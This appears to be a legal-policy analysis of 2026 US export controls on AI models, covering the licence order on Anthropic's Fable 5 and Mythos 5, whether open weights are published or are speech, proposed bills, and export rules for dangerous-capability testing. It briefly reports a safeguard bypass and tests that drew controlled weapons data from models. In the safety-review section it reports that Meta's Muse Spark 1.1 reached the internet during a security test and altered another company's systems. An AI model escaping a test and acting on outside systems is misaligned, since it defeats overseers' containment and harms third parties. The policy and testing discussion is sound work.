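Many users compress open models by rounding the weights, a technique called quantisation, so that they run on smaller computers. The rounded weights contain no information that was not in the originals, and anyone with the originals can produce them, so it would make little sense to treat a private rounded copy as a new secret. Still, this is open to dispute, because the Bureau of Industry and Security grouped quantisation with fine-tuning as further training in its 2025 provision on foreign-made weights.

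### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter meant Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Both models were closed, meaning that people used them over the internet while Anthropic kept the weights.

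According to Reddie, the government acted after a researcher at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said the flaws found this way were minor and already public.

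Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models.

Lutnick cited two legal powers:

- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.
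- Section 4817(b)(1) of the US export control statute lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

The first power is a poor fit for a worldwide ban. It concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreign persons everywhere, including a Canadian working in Toronto. The Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown accepts that reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but considers it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person on these grounds. It also points out that controlled technology has to be information for developing, producing or using some other item, and that the letter did not identify such an item.

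On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees without a licence. The letter kept the licence requirement for Fable 5, but coverage linked in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) suggests that this requirement had also ended by early August.

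Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, had already sued the government in Washington, DC, on 23 June. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the directive went beyond the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

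The court appears not to have ruled in the case by early December 2026. If Legion has regained access, the government can argue that the dispute is moot, which is how courts avoided the constitutional questions in *Stagg* and in the Damnjanovics' suit over their secrecy order.

### Can a model be published while its weights are secret?

The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic had "a plausible out" in section 734.7, which it describes as covering software that has been "widely disseminated". Anyone could sign up to use Fable 5, so perhaps the model was already published and therefore outside the EAR.

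Fable's weights probably do not count as published just because many people used the model. Section 734.7 is about what the public can get, and Anthropic's customers could send Fable questions and read its answers, but could not inspect the weights, copy them or give them to anyone else.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) evidently did not think that serving a model over the internet publishes its weights. Its Diffusion Rule defined a closed-weight model as one whose weights "are not published", and BIS expected developers to go on serving such models online to customers around the world.

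A better version of the argument starts from the government's treatment of access to Fable as an export of the model itself. If giving one Canadian access transfers the model, then giving everyone access looks like making the model available to the public. The government can reply that release and publication are separate tests, and that a customer with an account still has nothing to pass on, but then it is hard to say what Anthropic exported.

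The inconsistency is therefore better evidence that hosted access was not an export than that the model was published. The rest of the law also suggests that hosted access is not an export. According to Mayer Brown, BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think BIS lacks that power. When BIS set out in November 2026 to limit Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres, it required licences for the chips that go into them. Whether the text of a model's answers can be published, or controlled, is a separate question.

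If Anthropic had posted Fable's weights under a permissive licence in May, they would have been outside the EAR, and Lutnick's letter could not have brought them back under it. Export law therefore gives the government more power over a model whose developer can still monitor users and withdraw access than over one that nobody can recall. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

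The uncertain case is one where BIS sends a letter the day before a planned open release. The weights are still unpublished, so BIS could require a licence for sending them privately to a foreign partner. It is much less clear that BIS could forbid the posting, and nobody has tested it. The EAR expressly provide that making encryption software available online can be an export, but they have no such provision for weights. A letter that stopped a company from posting its weights would also raise a serious prior restraint problem.

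### White House policy

The Trump administration has generally wanted more American open-weight models. According to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official*, the administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, contrasted this approach in August 2025 with earlier talk of a ban. He said the country should produce the leading open models, both for other developers to build on and for export.

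A year later the White House exempted open models from its main AI safety measure, a voluntary system in which the government tests powerful models before their release. An executive order of June 2026 had called for the system, and officials showed the resulting framework to companies on 4 August. It applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and allows 30 days for the review, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Ramkumar describes the exemption as one for open models made by US companies.

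The framework depends on developers' cooperation, so it was never likely to reach Chinese models. A consultant quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it "was never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen.

The exemption may not last. On the day officials presented the framework, they told companies they were considering extending it to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. About a week later, a White House official told WIRED that the framework would cover open models within months, once they matched the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. This account comes from *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a summary of WIRED's report by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技.

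Officials were apparently torn. If only closed models could get the government's approval, businesses might avoid open ones, which would discourage American companies from making them. But a month of testing could also slow those companies down. Outsiders cannot easily check what has happened since, because the White House has not released the framework. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covers.

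None of this affects whether weights count as published. The framework is voluntary and concerns testing before release. A developer that skips the tests can still post weights under section 734.7, and a closed model that passes them is still subject to the EAR. Ramkumar reports, though, that executives think bypassing the review would be risky, and the June letter is a good reason to think so.

The administration has been harsher towards particular Chinese developers. In July 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, of covertly using American models' answers on a large scale to train its own. Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". An Entity List designation would restrict what Americans could send to Moonshot, but they could still send it their own published weights, and weights that Moonshot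 had already published would remain public.

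## Could the rules be changed to control open model weights?

BIS could probably bring openly released weights under the EAR by amending its regulations, without new legislation from Congress. To keep the weights from reaching foreign users, a rule would have to prevent their release, because nobody can recall downloaded files. Such a rule would also do little about the Chinese developers that publish most of the strongest open models.

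| Tool | Precedent | Could it stop a release? | Could BIS adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the government at release | Encryption source code | No | Yes |
| Keeping posted weights subject to the EAR | Gun files | Yes, if posting them also requires a licence | Probably |
| "Is informed" letter before release | The June 2026 letter to Anthropic | Perhaps, but nobody has tested this | Yes |
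| Statute requiring approval before release | Approval of aircraft and medicines | Yes | No |

### What BIS could do by rule

Suppose a US company plans to post the weights of a powerful new model under the MIT licence. The EAR do not currently require it to ask BIS for permission.

BIS could copy its notice rule for non-standard encryption, so that open weights would stop being subject to the EAR once the company releasing them had emailed officials their web address. But the company could send the email a minute before posting the weights, which would leave officials no time to act.

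Earlier notice would be more useful. If the company had to send the government its test results 30 days before release, the government could examine them, warn the operators of vulnerable computer systems and decide whether to use a stronger power. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would not have guaranteed that time. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Trahan, describes disclosures that developers would publish "before or when" they deploy a new model, so a developer could wait until release day.

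To control the release itself, BIS could treat weights as it treats ready-to-run gun files, which stay subject to the EAR after someone posts them. It would need to make these changes:

1. Amend section 734.7 so that the weights of certain models stay subject to the EAR even if they are public.
2. Require a licence to export them, for example by reviving category 4E091 without its exclusion for published weights. Otherwise they would probably be EAR99 and seldom need a licence.
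3. State that posting the weights where foreigners can download them is an export, as the EAR already do for encryption software.

The Seattle company would then need a licence before 1 March. BIS has done something similar without a new statute. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the bureau created its worldwide licence requirement for closed weights through an interim final rule, which an agency issues before it has dealt with public comments. Eight months earlier, Michael McCaul, a Republican committee chairman in the House, had said the government lacked "clear tools" to keep AI systems from adversaries, according to CoinGeek. BIS evidently thought it had the authority, but it dropped the rule before any court could decide whether it did.

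It would be hard to decide which weights to cover. A gun file has one use, but the same model can draft a letter or find flaws in a bank's software. The Diffusion Rule's measure, the amount of computing used in training, could cover a harmless model and miss a smaller one that was good at cyberattacks. A new rule would also bind people who had nothing to do with the training, such as a student who reposts the weights for friends abroad. Because BIS controls exports, the company could still give the weights to Americans after checking who they were, as Defense Distributed does with gun files, and one careless recipient could then put them online.

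### A letter in February

BIS could act fastest by sending the Seattle company an "is informed" letter before the release. The letter would name one model, so BIS would not have to define dangerous models in general. But BIS would have to learn of the release in time, and the White House's voluntary testing system exempts open models. BIS would also have to argue that posting weights is an export.

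Officials may not need a letter to restrict a release. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI limited its closed model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July 2026. A company planning an open release might comply with a similar request, especially after what happened to Anthropic. Because the request would be informal, the company would have no order to challenge in court.

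In an August letter, senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warned that it gives customers more reason to adopt Chinese open models (Office of Sen. Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

### Bills that would require approval

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, in which developers of advanced models would need approval before releasing them. A statute like this could regulate a model's release rather than its export, so it would not matter whether the weights counted as published or whether the person downloading them was American.

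*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), an analysis of the litigation risks, suggests borrowing from aircraft certification, staged drug approval and nuclear safety rules. These are good models for testing, but they help less with free speech questions, because no one claims that a product such as an aircraft engine is speech.

The definition of "release" would matter a great deal, because a developer could argue that a law about selling or operating models does not cover giving the weights away. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill, expressly counted the release of an open-source frontier model as deployment. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal later proposed mandatory government testing before the most powerful models reach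 the market.

Two House proposals would also let the government block dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, while the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that these orders are for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

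Emergency orders work better for closed models than for open ones. A company can switch off a hosted model after a problem appears, but officials have to issue an order about open weights before the release. For the first 18 months, the evaluators who are supposed to find the danger would not be in place, so officials would have to identify it without them.

### Are weights speech?

People cannot read weights the way a programmer reads source code. Rozenshtein (2024) bases the case against First Amendment protection for weights on this difference in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. People use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights serve mainly as instructions for a machine.

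The encryption cases support that distinction, because the judges protected source code but did not extend their rulings to object code. The Third Circuit's 2026 gun-file decision also helps the government, because it leaves purely functional code unprotected. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

An essay in Lawfare takes the opposing view, arguing that language models are "pure speech" because they model expressive activity, so restrictions on them should face strict scrutiny, the hardest test for the government to pass. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues instead for protecting the models' outputs, on the grounds that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails.

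Barthold's argument about outputs can be extended to weights. A ban on printing presses would restrict speech even though people don't read the presses themselves, and a ban on releasing weights could likewise restrict people's access to a model's answers. The government would reply that they can still use hosted models. That would not reassure a dissident who fears that a company will hand over their records or cut off their account. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* argues that activists need open models to fight authoritarianism.

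Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position in between. It argues that a chatbot's answer is hard to treat as a message from one person to another, because the chatbot can name a favourite Beatle that nobody at the company would choose. But the essay does not claim that weights have no First Amendment protection.

Weights are probably a tool and sometimes also a form of expression. A university group that posts a small model so that others can check its paper is using the weights much as Daniel Bernstein wanted to use his code. A company distributing a general-purpose model is mostly supplying a tool. A court applying intermediate scrutiny would also ask whether the restriction reduced the harm, which is hard to show if a similar foreign model is already online.

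### Safeguards either way

Vagle argues that any licensing regime for weights should carry First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This seems right. If Congress leaves the protections out, a court that later treats weights as speech could strike down the whole regime, perhaps just when the government needs it. Including them would only subject the government to some deadlines and court hearings, even if weights turn out to be only a tool.

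Under the *Freedman* safeguards, an agency might have 30 days to test the Seattle company's model. It would then have to either approve the release or go to court and prove that the release should be stopped. An "is informed" letter does not require this procedure.

The safeguards carry a risk. Thirty days may be too short to find a dangerous ability, and the government cannot undo a release that goes ahead because an official missed a deadline. A judge could reduce that risk with a brief order delaying release while the parties present their evidence. Some of that evidence might be classified, which would slow the hearing and make the evidence harder for the developer to contest.

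### Where control can still work

Developers lose control of weights when they publish them, but Khawam argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". The most obvious one is the developer, before release. Another is hardware, because training and running large models takes many chips, and chips are physical goods that publication cannot exempt from the EAR.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) adds hosting platforms such as Hugging Face, where people download weights, and the cloud companies that rent out servers to run them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for abandoning export controls that fail, but it too argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse.

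BIS cannot make Hugging Face remove published weights unless it first amends section 734.7 or Congress passes a new law. Even then, a foreign site could keep hosting the files. Cloud companies can watch for misuse of the largest models, but some open models are small enough to run on a personal device.

### The model released the next day

On 13 June 2026, the day after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised access without borders. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free from "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) say in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that none of this was a coincidence.

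Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so the letter could only have affected the timing and advertising of its release. That does little to help the case for American controls, because a strong open model was ready whatever the US government did.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also point to OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to many different models. Chinese open models accounted for less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, since they have chosen a service that makes switching easy, but the change is too large to dismiss. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that denying access to American models leads foreign customers to avoid depending on them.

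The best reply is that even a short delay can be valuable. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If an American company released weights as capable as the best closed model, attackers could have models that capable months sooner. Stopping the release would give software companies that time to find and fix flaws. A few months would help much less against a biological threat, since a new vaccine or a better surveillance system usually takes longer to develop than a software patch.

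This reply works only for the strongest American models. If the Seattle company's model is no better than GLM-5.2, stopping its release would gain almost no time and leave the market to Z.ai. A sensible rule would therefore cover only weights clearly more dangerous than anything already available, as the Diffusion Rule did for closed models. BIS would have to keep testing foreign releases to know which weights met that standard.

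### Should safety reviews cover open models?

MacCarthy thinks the White House was wrong to leave open models out of its testing system. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. It would be odd to exempt the new version from testing because Meta intended to give up control of it.

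Critics answer that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless, because users can sometimes remove them in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. That is true but not very persuasive, because the provider of a closed model can monitor the fine-tuning and close the customer's account. The critics' point is a reason to change the test. Evaluators should remove an open model's safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them, because an attacker would use that version.

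A review would have little force unless the government could block a model that failed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes degrees of openness, with full release only when there is credible evidence that developers can mitigate the risks. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* accepts that the government might sometimes prevent publication, but says this should be rare. Most of the industry is wary of even that. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Nvidia organised an open letter in July against limits the administration had considered. OpenAI and Google signed it late, and Anthropic had not signed by the end of the month.

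A ban would not stop a foreign intelligence service, but it could reduce casual misuse. Without Hugging Face or an American cloud company, a dangerous model would be harder to find and run, and ordinary businesses would avoid it. MacCarthy compares a ban to gun control, which can improve public safety even though some criminals still get guns.

For developers beyond the reach of American law, MacCarthy recommends cooperating with China and, to gain leverage, making safety compliance a condition of entry to the US market. The threat of exclusion would work best on companies that sell model access to American customers, because a developer that gives its weights away may have little American revenue to lose.

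## Which exemptions cover research on dangerous AI capabilities?

Neither the EAR nor the ITAR has an exclusion specific to AI safety testing. A team that tests whether a model can supply weapons knowledge has to rely on the general exclusions for public information and fundamental research. These can cover findings that the team publishes or plans to publish, but not new answers from the model that the team keeps secret because they are dangerous. The team may therefore need a licence to show such an answer to a foreign colleague.

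### What the models produced

Suppose a team at an AI company in San Francisco asks an unreleased model about pathogens and missiles. If everyone on the team is American and the answers stay in the United States, nobody has exported anything. But once a foreign colleague reads an answer, the company needs to know whether the answer contains controlled information.

The definitions of "technology" and "technical data" do not depend on who or what produced the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that the definitions cover a model's answers as well as an engineer's. The article presents the views of the Law Reform Institute, a group that works on AI policy and export controls. According to the Harvard Law Review, Rozenshtein has also suggested that individual answers could be technology under the EAR. This theory avoids a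 weakness in the June letter to Anthropic, because users plainly receive a model's answers but not its weights.

The institute tested publicly available models from four leading US developers, working with an expert who used to analyse ITAR coverage for DDTC. The testers asked plain questions about several categories of defence article on the Munitions List, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. Every model gave information that would likely count as ITAR technical data in at least one category.

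The test was a proof of concept and did not fully measure what the models could do. The institute did not make anything to check whether the answers were accurate, and it has withheld the categories to avoid helping people get around the ITAR. Outsiders therefore cannot check the expert's judgement, and DDTC has not ruled on it. Accuracy also matters legally, because a wrong dimension that would make the part fail is not obviously "required" to make anything. However, the institute used plain questions, and a determined user could probably get more from the models.

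### Are the answers already public?

Models learn from large amounts of public text, so many of their answers repeat published information and fall outside the export control rules. The institute gives three reasons why other answers may be subject to those rules.

One argument against treating a model's output as public is that a model can combine scattered facts into something that no source contains. The opposing view is that public facts stay public however someone arranges them, and *Stagg* supports this for simple compilations. If the model works out a new value, such as a tolerance that nobody had published, the institute's position is strong. But its position also covers "structured guidance" that a model assembles from public facts, and *Stagg* did not settle whether such guidance is new technical data. The government's theory in that case required the person compiling the facts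 to have expertise and a military purpose. A model may have the expertise, but it is hard to say whose purpose counts when a tester only wants to know whether the model will answer.

The ITAR's list of eight routes is another reason a model's output may fall outside the public domain. A model may have learned a detail about a missile from an ordinary website, which is not a listed route. Even if recombined public facts stay public, the ITAR may not treat that detail as public. But if a library book contains the same detail, the detail is in the public domain wherever the model found it. The argument is weak under the EAR, which treat information on open websites as published.

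The institute also argues, correctly, that a reply to one user is not publication, but this matters only if the information is new. Emailing someone a journal article does not publish it either, but the article is already outside the rules. A company might argue that a new answer is available to the public because anyone can ask the same question. That argument is doubtful if the model's answers vary, and it cannot apply to an unreleased model, which the public cannot use.

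Testers often cannot tell whether a model's answer is new, because they cannot search everything the model learned from. A company therefore has to guess whether an answer is new when deciding whether to show it to a foreign employee.

### When testing counts as fundamental research

If an answer is not already public, the company can ask whether it came from fundamental research. Companies can use the EAR exclusion, and under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* it does not depend on a journal accepting the work. This helps AI companies that publish research on their own websites.

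A safety team often has good reason not to publish everything. It might publish the model's score and a general account of the test but withhold the answers that would help someone make a weapon. What it publishes remains outside the EAR. But under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on withheld results, technology in the withheld answers is subject to the EAR, even though the company is withholding them to protect the public rather than a trade secret.

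Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the ITAR's exemption for fundamental research does not cover company laboratories. Moving the project to an American university might not help. If the company's contract forbids the university to release dangerous answers, the university has accepted a restriction on publication, and the research no longer qualifies.

The table assumes that the test takes place at a company and that the answers contain accurate information about a controlled item.

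| What the team has | EAR (civilian or dual-use item) | ITAR (military item) |
|---|---|---|
| An answer that repeats a library book | Outside | Public domain |
| An answer that repeats only an open website | Outside | Probably still technical data |
| A new answer that the team will publish in full | Outside, as fundamental research | Technical data, unless another route applies |
| A new answer that the company withholds | Subject to the EAR, though it may not need a licence | Technical data |

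The team might need a licence to show a new dual-use answer to one foreign expert, but not to post it publicly. The same was true of the details that the US board first wanted left out of the H5N1 papers. The government has good reason to control a secret recipe for a weapon, but the rule burdens researchers who are careful about who sees their results.

Answers about nuclear weapon design are a separate problem because they could be "born secret" under the Atomic Energy Act. A plan to publish would therefore not make them safe to share.

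### Foreign colleagues and foreign governments

*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) points out that the questions experts write for a test, the answers and the final report can all contain controlled information. Showing any of these to a foreign colleague can therefore be a deemed export. Khawam and Schnabel work at the Law Reform Institute, so the article is not independent support for the institute's argument.

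The EAR often allow this kind of sharing. Certain biological technology can go to the 43 members of the Australia Group without a licence, so a Canadian or British colleague may be able to see it, but a Brazilian or Chinese colleague would probably need a licence. Bloomfield and colleagues say a licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests in weeks. BIS can license repeated transfers to named people over several years, which helps a company that plans ahead but not one that suddenly needs a particular specialist.

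The ITAR are much stricter, and even their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover controlled information about biological agents. The simplest solution is to include only US persons on the team, which may exclude some of the best experts.

Foreign government testers face the same rules. For dual-use biology, Britain's AI Security Institute benefits from the country's membership of the Australia Group. An agency from a country outside the group might qualify for License Exception GOV if it is working with the United States or an allied government on biodefence or counterproliferation and will use the technology only for official purposes. Neither option covers ITAR technical data. If British officials in London test an American model and it outputs such data, the test could be an unlicensed export.

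A Just Security essay argues that the company that runs the model would be the exporter, even if a user tricked the model into answering, because civil liability does not require intent. *Stagg* left that point open. The essay recommends that companies adopt the control plans that universities and defence contractors already use, with logs of who used an internal model and checks on who has access.

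American testers also have to consider the EAR's controls on assisting weapons programmes. Bloomfield and colleagues think good-faith testing is not assistance, but they want BIS to say so because a researcher could otherwise fear prison. Their view must be right, since the purpose of the testing is to prevent such weapons.

OpenAI sought a broader solution in October 2025, when Lehane (2025), its chief global affairs officer, asked the White House to have BIS and DDTC issue general authorisations for safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, or confirm that companies did not need them. Five weeks later, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a licence exception and a matching ITAR exemption. They would limit these to approved organisations and might require staff screening, record-keeping and audits, with access only for people from low-risk countries.

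Those limits are sensible because a file of a model's best answers about weapons would be valuable to a spy. Bloomfield and colleagues also see a benefit in the present rules, since a company that might be liable for what its model tells foreign users has a reason to test the model before release. An exemption confined to testing would preserve that incentive.

### The NSA's request

Withholding research results can change their export control status. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) presents better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Once it was published, anyone could discuss its methods with foreign colleagues without an EAR licence.

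OpenAI and Anthropic took a different approach to their next findings. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

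The statement did not announce a pause in research. But *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had paused such work at the NSA's request. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says it is unclear whether all the companies did. According to Reuters, the NSA is also considering security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

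A company does not break the law merely by refusing a request. None of these accounts mentions an order behind the request, but "is informed" letters are confidential, so outsiders cannot rule one out. Such a letter could require a licence to share unpublished technology with foreign staff, but it would be a poor basis for stopping Americans from doing mathematics at home. The Invention Secrecy Act applies only if someone has filed a patent application. Officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls. That does not ordinarily include a private company's discovery, though a government contract could change that.

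The companies' decision to withhold their methods may matter more under export law than the request does. If those methods are technology for a controlled item, such as code-breaking software, the companies may need a licence to show them to some foreign employees.

Refusing the NSA would still be risky. Anthropic had already received one binding letter in June, and VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, in what resembles "a secret regulatory regime". In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a state commission's supposedly advisory notices to a book distributor were an unlawful prior restraint because they implied a threat of prosecution. A company that felt coerced could cite that case. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has instead said that the government is right to decide who sees such work and when.

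Around 1980, cryptographers accepted a voluntary review proposed by a study group that the American Council on Education had convened. Authors could refuse any changes the NSA wanted. The 2026 request goes much further, because it asks companies to stop research before anyone knows what they will find.

The NSA has a reason to go further, because officials fear that China could steal the companies' work, and China cannot steal a method that nobody has discovered. But the weaknesses are in the mathematics, so researchers elsewhere can find them independently. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Geo News, said, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

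A right to see findings first would be closer to the old system if researchers could still publish afterwards. But Davida's fear that voluntary review would become compulsory looks more reasonable now that the NSA has shared proposed rules with the companies.
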